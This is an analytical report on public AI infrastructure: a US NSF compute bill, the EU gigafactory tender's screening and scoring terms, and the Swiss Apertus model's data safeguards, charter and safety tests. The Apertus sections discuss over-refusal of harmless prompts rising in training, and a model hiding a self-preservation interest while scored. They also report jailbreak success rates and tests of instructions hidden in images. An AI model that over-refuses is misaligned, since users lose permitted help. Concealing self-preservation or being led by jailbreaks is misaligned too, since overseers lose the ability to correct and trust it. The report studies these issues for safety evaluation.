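The House committee sent its version of H.R. 2385 to the full House on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to 0, after adding an amendment to make the resources work together. This was still the latest action listed in early September in LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), an entry in a legislation-tracking database. The Senate referred S. 4441 to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced. In June, Section 423 was still part of a discussion draft with no bill number. Like Bernie Sanders's bill, H.R. 2385 and S. 4441 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

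If the House committee's version passed, it might change little, because it would establish the resource only if the NSF's director decided the pilot had been "successful", a term it does not define. The director would be judging the agency's own programme, probably on the kind of measures the agency has suggested to the new operator.

Without waiting for a law, the NSF could restore much of what Congress has removed. It has to agree a detailed plan with the San Diego centre within three months of the award, and another for reviewing applications within a year. In the second plan, it could include a short set of questions about misuse and a rule that anyone who lies in the answers loses access.

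## The EU AI gigafactories: safety terms in a purchasing contract

The NSF can steer its new operator through plans that both must agree on. The EU will have a more distant relationship with its AI gigafactories, because private consortia will run them and public bodies will only buy computing time. Any safety condition beyond the general law therefore has to go into the purchase contract.

The lead buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and 38 countries fund supercomputers. It opened bidding for up to seven centres on 30 July 2026. According to Agence Europe, 18 member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, have signed an agreement to buy computing time jointly with it.

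The legal basis is Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026, which added gigafactories to the joint undertaking's mission. A draft from the Council of the EU (2025) opens by citing the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and credits the EU with "setting guardrails". Those words are in the recitals, which give a law's reasons but create no duties. The original proposal, in a document of the Council of the EU, attributes the public interest in the scheme to "expanding and strengthening the European AI compute infrastructure". The articles that the tender relies on cover the size of the centres, limits on public money, ownership of the lead company and public oversight.

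### What the public side pays

The joint undertaking wants four medium centres and three large ones. Each would open at a reduced size (phase 1) and expand if the EU finds more money (phase 2).

| | Medium centres (Lot 1) | Large centres (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment per centre, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
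| EU payment per centre, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| EU total for the lot | Up to €2 billion | Up to €3 billion |

These figures come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), which count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. One of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips counts as 7.27 H100s, so about 14,000 of them would equip a large centre. JUPITER, the most powerful of the EU's existing AI factories, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

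The EU would pay €1 billion in phase 1 (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million) and could add €4 billion in phase 2 (4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million). Participating countries must at least match this €5 billion, which would bring public funding to at least €10 billion. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects this to attract more than €20 billion from private investors.

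Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states and the European Parliament still have to settle.

The 17 percent cap on the EU's share applies to spending on computing equipment, not buildings or running costs. A medium centre would need about €590 million of equipment to earn its first €100 million from the EU, and about €2.9 billion to earn the full €500 million. A large centre would need about €5.9 billion to earn the full €1 billion. With matching money from the member states, public purchases would come to roughly a third of the cost of the equipment.

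The consortium has up to 18 months after signing to open its centre, and the public buyers start paying only once it has passed a technical audit. Payments then run for five years. This gives the buyers more leverage than a grant would, since they can refuse to pay for a service that doesn't meet the contract. How much this leverage improves safety depends on what the contract requires.

### What a consortium has to promise

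The project must comply with the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR matters a good deal because a computing centre stores other people's data. The AI Act matters less, because its duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on the companies that develop them, and renting out chips doesn't make a consortium a developer. The Act might affect the consortium more directly where it offers a finished AI service to a ministry, but it would apply there even without the clause.

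EuroHPC JU also requires each centre to be a facility of "secure and trustworthy AI". To show this, bidders must give assurances that data will stay within the EU's legal boundaries, that EU or national law will govern the centre's core operations, and that organisations outside the EU can't interfere with it. A consortium could honour all these assurances while a customer used its machines to train a model that helps people break into computer systems.

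#### Screening users

The firmest term on users requires each centre to have a "robust screening mechanism" for access requests that covers all of the centre's capacity. If an agreement with an organisation from outside the EU might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security, a Public Governance Body must approve it first.

The EU's screening goes further in one respect than the customer checks that California dropped from SB 53. Those checks covered only very large training runs, but the EU's screening covers everyone, including someone who wants a few chips for a weekend to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

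California's drafters specified what an operator had to find out, including the customer's business purpose, but bidders for a gigafactory design their own mechanism. The joint undertaking's stated concerns are mostly about who the user is. A European company could train a model on dangerous pathogens without the Public Governance Body's approval. The centre might turn the company away, but only if the consortium had decided to ask about such work.

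The joint undertaking has been inconsistent about who may use the centres. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides from June, limited users to "like-minded countries", meaning those whose companies may bid. The press release of 30 July offered the service to residents of the participating states, while the tender specifications, published the same day, call the centres "open to a global user base". The slides were marked preliminary, so bidders will presumably follow the specifications, which are the least restrictive of the three.

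#### The Public Governance Body

The Commission and the countries that pay for a centre will sit on its Public Governance Body. Besides approving sensitive foreign access, the body must authorise any substantial change to the centre's legal, financial or ownership structure and any significant shift in its strategic purpose. It will also monitor what types of users the centre admits and how the centre screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, it "may suggest additional measures".

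A regulator could normally order such measures. The body can veto a sale of the centre to foreign investors, but its listed powers don't include stopping a training run or delaying the release of a model. The board that Petropoulos and colleagues proposed for a CERN for AI would have had both powers, but it would have run its own laboratory, whereas most work at a gigafactory will belong to private customers. Computing time would be hard to sell if a public body could halt any customer's work at will. A narrower power, such as halting work that fails a published test, would deter fewer customers.

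The members also have a reason to be lenient. They want the centre to succeed, and the host government may have spent hundreds of millions of euros on it. A minister who had just opened a gigafactory would be reluctant to announce that its screening was poor.

#### Sensitive work

The centres may take on dual-use work, which has both civilian and military applications. EuroHPC JU gives defence-related research and simulations of critical infrastructure as examples. For such work, the consortium must add security measures, follow the EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2) and protect the site physically. The minimum requirements do not include handling formally classified information.

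This clause covers facility security, which would help to stop the theft of a dangerous model, but it doesn't require anyone to consider whether the work is too dangerous to do. It would allow a project to build a model for designing pathogens as long as the facility was secure.

#### Guardrails as a service

The clearest references to the safety of AI systems are in the list of services that the public bodies will buy. There are three layers:

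1. Layer 1 gives experts direct access to the chips, with software for scheduling their work.
2. Layer 2 adds a managed platform for building, training and adapting models.
3. Layer 3 offers finished models and tools that a public office or small firm can use without AI specialists.

Layer 3 includes "AI guardrails for safety and compliance" and tools for checking whether a system follows rules such as the AI Act. The guardrails are filters and checks around a finished model. Layer 3 will initially take up half of the computing time the public side buys at medium centres and 40 percent at large ones.

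These guardrails are useful for a town hall that wants a chatbot, because its staff probably couldn't build good filters themselves and the centre can maintain one set for hundreds of offices. But they don't cover Layers 1 and 2, where catastrophic risks are more likely to arise because a customer can train a powerful new model or remove the safeguards from an existing one. The guardrails are also optional, so a customer could presumably leave them switched off.

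### Large customers and the exemption from sovereignty

The tender allows a centre to rent capacity to "anchor customers", large buyers whose long contracts help finance the centre. These may include hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). They can run their own services on the capacity they rent, and those services don't have to meet the sovereignty terms that apply to the rest of the centre.

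The reason for the exemption is mostly financial. Public purchases cover only part of the cost, and lenders want evidence of other customers who can pay. Open Future cites a Commission impact assessment which found that data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. An American company would struggle to meet the sovereignty terms, which are meant to keep the centre beyond the reach of foreign laws, because it has to obey American law. Without the exemption, it would probably rent elsewhere.

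Somewhat oddly, the consortium may not subcontract core technical operations to a company outside the EU, but it may rent such a company a large part of the building.

The exemption doesn't cover screening. EuroHPC JU applies the duty to screen final users to the whole centre "without exception", explicitly including capacity that hyperscalers manage or resell. This is sensible, because otherwise a user the centre had refused could rent the same chips from a hyperscaler. Screening also doesn't depend on who owns the company doing it, so an American firm can comply.

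Enforcing it will be harder, because a hyperscaler resells time to its own customers and may regard their names as confidential. The centre would have to see the customer list, or trust the hyperscaler to screen customers and then audit the results itself. The Public Governance Body would be one step further from those customers, since it would monitor the centre rather than the hyperscaler.

### How the joint undertaking will score the bids

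A bidder that fails a minimum requirement is disqualified. The others compete for points, so the weights show how much a bidder gains by spending on safety rather than something else.

The joint undertaking calculates three scores, each out of 100. X1 measures the quality of the project, with 40 percent for the technical plan, 20 percent for its impact and 40 percent for its finances. X2 measures the size of the centre and the quality of its services, weighted equally. X3 measures the price of the computing time. The final score is 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3.

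Multiplying each criterion by its weights gives its share of the final 100 points:

| What the evaluators score | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Price of the computing time | 25 |
| Financing and business plan | 20 |
| Number of chips | 12.5 |
| Services in Layers 1 and 2 | 6.25 |
| Services in Layer 3, including guardrails and audit tools | 6.25 |
| EU added value, mainly sovereignty | 6 |
| Benefit to European AI, industry and skills | 4 |
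| Power supply, sustainability and energy efficiency | 3.6 |
| User support, security and the screening of users | 3 |
| Speed in training and running models | 3 |
| Site, equipment, supply chain, work plan and experience | 10.4 |

No criterion is specifically about model safety. The closest is Layer 3, where the evaluators will consider eight kinds of service. Five concern the models and ways of using them, and the other three are guardrails, safety compliance tools and auditing mechanisms. These three have no points of their own, but they would be worth about 2.3 points in total if the evaluators weighted all eight equally.

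Price has a much larger effect. The cheapest bidder gets full marks for price, and a rival whose price is 10 percent higher gets 91 out of 100, which lowers its final score by about 2.3 points. A bidder could therefore offer no safety tools, cut its price by a tenth and end up with about the same score. That would still be a poor strategy, because public offices want these tools and would notice their absence. But a bidder would have little reason to pay for excellent guardrails rather than adequate ones.

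Sovereignty has 6 points and also affects the marks for several other criteria, including the technical concept and the supply chain. It also has a minimum score, so a bid that gets fewer than 35 of the 60 marks for EU added value is eliminated, however cheap it is. Energy efficiency, finance and security have minimum scores too. The joint undertaking sets no minimum for guardrails, although a bidder that shows no clear path to offering Layer 3 services will lose a lot of marks.

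The quality of a centre's screening is scored under a criterion worth 3 points, which also covers user support, cybersecurity and the location of technical staff. A bidder with a mediocre screening mechanism might lose half a point. But having some mechanism is a minimum requirement that applies for the whole contract.

The joint undertaking also requires a consortium to have built and operated a data centre or AI facility of at least 5 megawatts and to have earned at least €5 million from serving a range of customers. The consortium doesn't need any record of detecting misuse. Five to seven technical experts and three to six financial experts will advise on the bids. The technical experts need know-how relevant to the call, which could include AI safety but doesn't have to.

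### What follows from a breach

The framework contract governs penalties for breach, and a model of it is annexed to the call. Bidders accept its terms when they submit a tender. The specifications still make much of the buyers' position clear.

Before the award, the joint undertaking rejects any tender that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, and it can exclude or fine a bidder that makes false declarations. The requirements still apply after the award, so a centre that stopped screening its users would be in breach. The framework contract also has a separate article containing the rule on approving foreign access.

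The strongest sanction is probably withholding the second round of funding. Four-fifths of the EU's planned contribution comes in phase 2, and EuroHPC JU makes it conditional on the consortium meeting its "contractual objectives and obligations". A consortium expecting another €400 million from the EU, and the same amount from its government, would take seriously a warning about screening.

Carrying out the threat would hurt the EU as well. In phase 1, a medium centre might have 25,000 H100-equivalents, barely more than JUPITER already has. If the EU refused to pay for the expansion, it would have spent €100 million on something that wasn't really a gigafactory. Officials would hesitate to do that over a few badly screened users, for the same reason they hesitate to shut down a whole project. Smaller deductions from the regular payments would be easier to use, as long as the contract allows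 them for poor screening as well as for ordinary service failures such as downtime.

If the dangerous behaviour came from a customer, the obvious response would be to cut that customer off, which the consortium could do quickly because it controls the machines. But an anchor customer runs its own part of the centre, so the consortium would have to either persuade it to act or switch off its capacity, which would also cut off perhaps thousands of innocent users.

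The contract lasts up to six and a half years. After that, the consortium will still own the building and the chips, but any duty that exists only in the contract will have ended unless the public side buys more computing time.

### Will AI from the centres be safe?

The EU has promised that AI from the centres will follow its standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics, as Agence Europe also reports. This promise can now be compared with the tender's terms. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes the scheme as the world's largest public-private partnership for developing "trustworthy AI".

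The terms support the promise on data protection and security very well. Bidders have to explain how they will keep data in the EU, encrypt it, isolate sensitive work and prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. They also need certification for managing information security, or a dated plan to get it. The specifications list these measures under "trustworthiness", which suggests that the word refers to the centre and its computers rather than the models trained there.

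The tender has no award criterion on ethics. Its safety terms are the services in Layer 3 and the duty to comply with the AI Act. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the Act wherever it trained the model, so models sold there have to meet the same EU safety standards whether they were trained in a gigafactory or in Texas. A customer that trained a model in a gigafactory and sold it only outside the EU might escape the Act's duties on developers, and nothing in the tender's safety terms would replace those duties.

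The promise is therefore roughly true, but the law already does what it attributes to the gigafactories. The centres themselves only make compliance easier for small customers. Frontier developers have their own compliance staff and don't need this help, though a large centre could, within days, train a model past the Act's threshold for extra safety duties.

The joint undertaking could still attach safety terms to the computing time it buys. It allocates time on its existing supercomputers through calls with their own access rules. It could do the same with its share of the gigafactories, and require anyone who trains a large model on public time to test the model for dangerous abilities before release. Public bodies can ask a centre to set aside a single large block of capacity for training big models, and the consortium must try to provide it. A European frontier model might well be trained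 on such a block, and a testing requirement in the access rules would cover it without any change to the consortium's contract. The requirement wouldn't cover the private customers who use the rest of the centre.

### Hyperscalers, demand and American chips

Critics have focused on sovereignty. In March 2026, before the tender opened, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) argued that it would be inconsistent to give publicly funded capacity to the hyperscalers whose dominance the scheme is meant to reduce. It wanted European users to get priority and any consortium controlled by a hyperscaler to be excluded.

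The joint undertaking partly accepted the association's position. A company under EU control must lead each consortium, but hyperscalers can still be anchor customers. Bidders that rely on a few large customers at first must show how they will bring in a wider range of European customers over time.

Open Future sees a deeper problem in the EU's assumption that European companies, researchers and public bodies will want computing on this scale. Building this capacity in advance also steers European AI towards methods that need it. If the demand doesn't appear, a centre will depend on its global customers for longer than planned.

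Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that the EU has committed a small sum and that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware. Bidders may propose European chips for phase 2, but they don't have to.

These objections are not about dangerous models, but weak demand would also affect safety, because the consortium both screens users and depends on their fees. A centre with idle chips and a loan to repay will be tempted to accept a doubtful customer's explanation. The scoring adds to this pressure. Bidders earn marks for letters of intent and contracts with future customers, so some will have sought commitments from their main users before they have a screening system.

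Keeping hyperscalers out would make the centres more independent, but it could make customer screening worse for the first few years. A new European consortium would have to learn how to handle fraud and misuse among its customers, which large American cloud companies already do every day.

### Four deadlines and no contract

On 22 October 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had extended the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none. The lack of bids by then was weak evidence of low interest, because companies seldom submit a 300-page tender three weeks early.

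EuroHPC JU then separated the two lots on 5 November. It gave bidders for the medium centres until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share of the money. The joint undertaking can't award a contract without a firm commitment from the host country. It kept the December deadline for large centres but asked anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid to enter it again through a new link.

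At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported another extension, to 30 December, to give bidders for the large centres more time. Spain is preparing one of these bids. Its consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

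Neither lot had closed by early December, so no consortium had a contract and nobody was yet required to screen anyone. The Commission still expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to start that year. With up to 18 months to prepare, the first centres could open in the second half of 2028.

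## Switzerland's Apertus: a public model aligned to a written charter

Apertus, Latin for "open", is a Swiss language model that public institutions built and trained to follow written principles. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, CSCS contributed over 10 million hours of chip time on its Alps supercomputer. The ETH Board, which supervises the two universities and four research institutes, also provided funding, as did partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom.

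Apertus's builders wanted to offer a blueprint for "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" AI, and a base on which others could make chatbots, translation systems and teaching tools. The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), and its permissive licence allows commercial use. The team trained it on text in 1,811 languages, including Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak. They published the data recipes and code along with the weights, which makes Apertus a fully open model. Joshua Tan, who proposed the Airbus for AI, maintains a service that offers Apertus outside Switzerland.

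*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, describes safeguards at each stage of training. The team argues that alignment alone can't keep dangerous information from users, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safety behaviour. The safeguards therefore start with the training data.

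### What the team removed from the data

Most of the training text came from copies of web pages that others had collected between 2013 and 2024. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors to stay away, but developers who respect these files usually check them only at the time of collection. The Apertus team checked the January 2025 files for the top million English and top million non-English domains, and deleted older copies from any site that had since opted out. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest. If a site had no such file, the team kept its pages.

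The team then replaced email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with markers. Software can find these easily because they follow a fixed format. The filter didn't search for a person's name next to a diagnosis, which is much harder to find.

The team trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5 percent of documents in each that scored as most toxic. The classifiers learned from examples of violence, abuse, and prejudice about race, gender, religion and disability. The other languages, including Romansh, had no classifier.

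These filters protect privacy, respect website owners' wishes and, to some extent, limit toxic language. They don't address the problem that led the team to start with the data. A paper on making a virus more contagious could pass them all, since it contains no toxic language or bank details and its publisher may never have opted out. A filter for dangerous biology would have fitted the argument better.

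The team also excluded material with overly restrictive licences from the later stages of training. In a trial on the 8B model, this reduced average performance by roughly 6 percent and halved the score on one version of a general knowledge test. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this "a trade-off we accept as necessary".

### The Goldfish method

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. A model that sees a passage many times may learn to recite it, which is a problem if the passage is under copyright or contains private details. Apertus uses the Goldfish loss, a method from 2024 that leaves some tokens out of the lesson:

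L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the earlier tokens. Training lowers L by raising these probabilities. Gᵢ is 1 for tokens that count toward L and 0 for tokens left out, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

Apertus's training loss excludes 2 percent of tokens. A formula selects each one based on the 50 tokens before it, so repeated copies of a passage have the same gaps. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it reaches a token it was not trained to predict there, and its output tends to diverge from the original.

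To test this, the team planted extracts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, in the training data and repeated some of them 128 times. It then gave the trained models the start of each extract and compared the next 500 tokens they produced with the original. The measure, Rouge-L, is the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, as a share of the original. Extracts the models had never seen and extracts they had seen 128 times both scored about 0.18. Unseen extracts score above zero because any two passages of English have some words in common.

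The method fails on near-duplicates. Of 10,672 extracts, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with different line breaks and spacing. One extra line break changes where the formula puts the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what is hidden in another. Reciting the Constitution is harmless, but a recent novel pirated in several formats would be vulnerable in the same way.

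Short strings are also poorly protected. If the model leaves out one token in 50, a ten-token string, perhaps a phone number, has only an 18 percent chance of containing a gap (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The filter for personal data didn't cover phone numbers either.

### The Swiss AI Charter

The team wrote a charter of a little over two pages to guide the model's behaviour. It draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. It has 11 articles, each with three to nine clauses. The percentages below come from a survey in which Swiss residents said how far chatbots should follow each article.

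| Article | Agreed, excluding neutral answers (%) | Answered "always/definitely yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 99.4 | 75.2 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | 99.4 | 87.1 |
| 3. Respectful communication | 95.4 | 70.3 |
| 4. Preventing harm | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 97.5 | 67.6 |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 92.6 | 61.8 |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 94.9 | 61.0 |
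| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 96.4 | 72.6 |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 93.6 | 59.5 |
| 10. Human agency | 96.7 | 70.2 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 95.8 | 66.1 |

Much of the charter describes a good assistant, which should write clearly, check its facts and be polite. Article 4 covers the refusal of harmful requests. Only Article 10 addresses loss of control, and it has three clauses.

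Clause 10.1 tells the AI to "ensure" that humans always keep ultimate control and the final say over decisions, but it doesn't specify which humans. If a company sets Apertus to work on a task and a customer tells it to stop, both have a claim to the final say. Someone who has downloaded the weights is also a human in control, whatever they plan to do. The word "ensure" is slightly worrying too, because a system responsible for ensuring human control has a reason to interfere when people choose to hand a decision to software. A duty to accept correction and shutdown would be narrower and probably safer, but Article 10 mentions neither.

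Clause 10.2 of the charter forbids the AI from "developing, implying, or expressing separate interests", including self-preservation and power-seeking. These are the right things to worry about, since a system with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on and gather resources. But the team trained Apertus by scoring its answers. A judge can mark down an answer in which the model asks not to be switched off, but can't tell whether a model that says nothing has the same interest. This training could therefore stop the model from expressing the interest without removing it.

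Under Clause 10.3, the AI should prevent unhealthy dependence by supporting people's independence in making decisions. This is the easiest of the three to apply, because a reader can see whether a chatbot encouraged someone to think for themselves about, for example, leaving a job.

A text-only model as weak as the first Apertus poses no serious danger of loss of control. Writing such rules early is still sensible, while mistakes in the wording are harmless.

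### How another model applies the charter

The charter affects Apertus mainly through another model, Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The process has five steps:

1. Qwen sorts practice questions by whether the answer depends on a person's ideology. With some additions from other collections, this gave 72,698 controversial questions and 380,537 others.
2. Five models from the Llama and Qwen families write answers, as does an early version of Apertus.
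3. For each controversial question, Qwen reads the whole charter, the question and an answer, then rates the answer from 1 to 9.
4. The team averages the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gives to each. If Qwen puts 60 percent on a 7 and 40 percent on an 8, the score is 7.4. Qwen then compares the five best answers in pairs to rank them.
5. A training algorithm called QRPO compares each answer with ten that Apertus wrote to the same question. An answer that does at least as well as eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8. The algorithm makes answers with high rewards more likely, while limiting how far Apertus drifts from its earlier behaviour.

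For all other questions, an ordinary reward model called Skywork scores the answers. Its developers trained it on 26 million pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer was better, so it reflects general ideas of correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

Under this division, Qwen would probably class a question about how to grow a pathogen as uncontroversial, because the factual answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Skywork would then evaluate the answer without using Article 4. Apertus might still learn to refuse, but its refusal would reflect another developer's idea of harm. The charter has only a small role in training outside the controversial questions. For example, it supplied 226 of the more than 4 million examples in an earlier stage.

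The sorting is also rough. Qwen's labels matched those of human volunteers 73 percent of the time, though the volunteers were unanimous on only 52 percent of the questions.

The team checked Qwen's scoring by having it make good answers progressively worse, then testing whether it could rank the versions correctly. This shows that Qwen can detect flaws it introduced itself, but it is little evidence that Swiss readers would agree with how Qwen rates two competent answers about immigration. Qwen is also instructed not to explain its ratings, so an auditor could repeat the scoring but wouldn't learn why an answer got a 4.

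### What the survey can show

The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through an ETH laboratory and a website for paid research volunteers, and used the answers of the 88 percent who passed an attention check. It reports average agreement of 97.3 percent, excluding neutral answers, although the rates it lists for the 11 articles average 96.4 percent. With neutral answers included in the total, about 91 percent of answers were favourable.

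These results make it unlikely that any article offends a large part of the population, which is useful to know before training a model on the charter. But almost everyone favours preventing harm, and people disagree about what is harmful. Someone who wants more immigration and someone who wants less could both support respectful communication, yet object to Apertus's answers about asylum. A tougher test would be to show people two answers to a difficult question and ask which one a public model should give. Researchers could also test a rival charter, such as one that put free expression first, which might get just as much support.

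Participants also ranked the articles by importance. They put knowledge and reasoning first and ranked human agency and preventing harm highly. They ranked resolving value conflicts relatively low, even though that article is meant to guide the model when two others conflict.

It is also unclear who had the authority to adopt the charter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they developed it themselves and plan to invite institutions and communities to help refine it. Their account of the process includes the survey but no decision by parliament, the ETH Board or any other public body. Researchers can reasonably decide how their own model should behave, as companies do, but the name "Swiss AI Charter" suggests a national decision. Schneier's case for public AI also depends on voters or their representatives having some influence over the design, while the survey let about 140 people approve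 or reject a text that others had written.

The charter falls well short of a safety mandate. Article 10 places its duties on "the AI", which nobody can fine or dismiss. Qwen scores answers during training, but a low score only affects what Apertus learns and doesn't block its release. If the ETH Board adopted the charter and set a minimum score for release, the duty would fall on the developers, who could be held to it.

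### Jailbreaks, LinguaSafe and manual tests

Apertus's developers chose not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They argue that users can remove an open model's safety training anyway, and that too much of it makes a model less useful. Whoever deploys Apertus must therefore add guardrails.

The argument is convincing when applied to skilled attackers but weaker for everyone else. Retraining a model takes some knowledge and hardware, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website. In the HarmBench safety test, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 10.3 percent of direct requests and 36.2 percent of human-written jailbreaks.

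A safety advisory in the report warns that Apertus may invent facts and produce toxic text, and says people should deploy it only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". Some deployers can realistically do this. The canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, can presumably test it on old ones first. A hobbyist who downloads the 8B model at home almost certainly won't do any of this, and the advisory doesn't require it. The EU's tender for gigafactories, by contrast, includes ready-made guardrails for small offices.

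The team tested both sizes of Apertus on LinguaSafe, a set of harmful prompts in 12 languages. The scores weight harmful answers by severity, and lower is better.

| Type of harm | 70B, English | 70B, average of 12 languages | 8B, English | 8B, average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes and illegal acts | 39.1 | 40.1 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| Explicit content | 49.6 | 48.8 | 51.1 | 51.8 |
| Fairness and justice | 57.8 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
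| Harm and misuse | 42.0 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 43.2 |
| Privacy and property | 55.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 | 55.9 |

Apertus is about as safe in other languages as in English. This had been a concern because most safety training is in English, and translating a harmful request is a well-known way around it. Its safety scores are less encouraging. LinguaSafe's creators reported 21 to 45 percent for other open-weight models, using a slightly different calculation. The Apertus team also lists LinguaSafe in an appendix on problems it found with safety tests, so small differences in scores shouldn't count for much.

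LinguaSafe covers 12 languages, including Thai, Serbian and Bengali, but none of Switzerland's four official languages, so a Swiss school could not learn directly from it how Apertus handles harmful questions in French.

The developers also tested the released models by hand. They tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and with other knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. They looked for medical disinformation and false claims about private people, and checked whether Apertus could write propaganda in languages with few speakers. The propaganda test suits a model with so many languages, because few moderators can read the less common ones. An appendix divides the risks into malicious and misguided use, and puts some others out of scope.

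The Apertus team found room for improvement but nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release". The team was judging its own model, which the Public AI Network's proposal for oversight inside public institutions would allow. It also set up a public page where users can report bad answers. These reports should help with later versions but can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

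### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The project released an update, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement from the model's official international deployer, says the update strengthens adherence to the charter. The charter is now called the Apertus Charter, a more modest and accurate name.

Apertus 1.5 can process images and sound, reason before it answers and use software tools more effectively. The 70B version is still well behind the strongest open-weight models on most tests. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". Tool use makes Article 10 more relevant, because a model that can act has more ways to get out of control than one that only produces text.

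The data safeguards are weaker for the new material. The team extended the Goldfish method to images and sound and applied opt-outs where it could, according to *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on the update (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). Some image collections record only where a picture was stored, not whose website it appeared on, so the team couldn't check whether the owner had opted out. To screen out sexual or violent pictures, it mostly relied on filtering that each collection's publishers had already done.

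#### The charter against mathematics

The team replaced the 1-to-9 scores with written feedback. After the model answers a prompt, a newer Qwen model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to improve it. The team then calculates how likely each part of the answer would have been if the model had seen the advice first, and trains the model towards those probabilities so that it behaves as if it had received the advice. This stage used 8,354 safety prompts, so the charter now applies directly to harmful requests as well as political ones, which largely closes the gap in the first version.

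However, only the 8B model went through this stage before release. The team skipped the stage for the 70B model because, in trials, it seemed to make that model worse at mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to an inconsistent setting elsewhere in the training. Once they corrected it, the stage improved the 70B model's charter score by 2.4 percent and left most other abilities unchanged.

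The team faced a similar choice over which model should write the feedback. The model followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers, with a win rate of 73.2 percent, compared with 67.4 percent when Qwen wrote the feedback. But self-criticism lowered mathematics performance by about 3 percent, so the team used Qwen.

Each decision is defensible, since a model that nobody uses does little good. But the first Apertus team accepted a loss of roughly 6 percent to respect data licences, which are legally enforceable. The project departed from its charter to avoid smaller or temporary losses, and nobody outside the project had the power to object.

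The charter score is also hard to interpret. The 8B model's score rose by 9.9 points in the charter stage, but by 22.5 points in the stage before, when a judge rewarded helpfulness without access to the charter. Several articles are about writing good answers, so a more helpful model probably scores better without becoming any safer. A separate score for Articles 4 and 10 would be more informative.

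#### Wider tests and a condition for downloading

The manual tests before release covered nine areas, up from five. The additions included sexual abuse, offensive cybersecurity and instructions hidden in images to hijack the model. None of the nine headings refers to self-preservation or resistance to human control.

Xu and colleagues also found that unnecessary refusals rose sharply in the final stages of training. The model became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

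One of the new benchmarks, WMDP, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A high score is a warning sign, but the report includes WMDP in an average for "bias, safety, and cultural knowledge" in which higher is better. The 70B model's WMDP score rose from 53.3 to 55.9 percent before the final stages of training, so its safety average improved partly because it answered more of these questions correctly. The rise is small, and a Qwen model that anyone can download scored 70 percent, so Apertus adds little to the danger. But a public body that used the average to choose a model would be giving models credit for dangerous knowledge.

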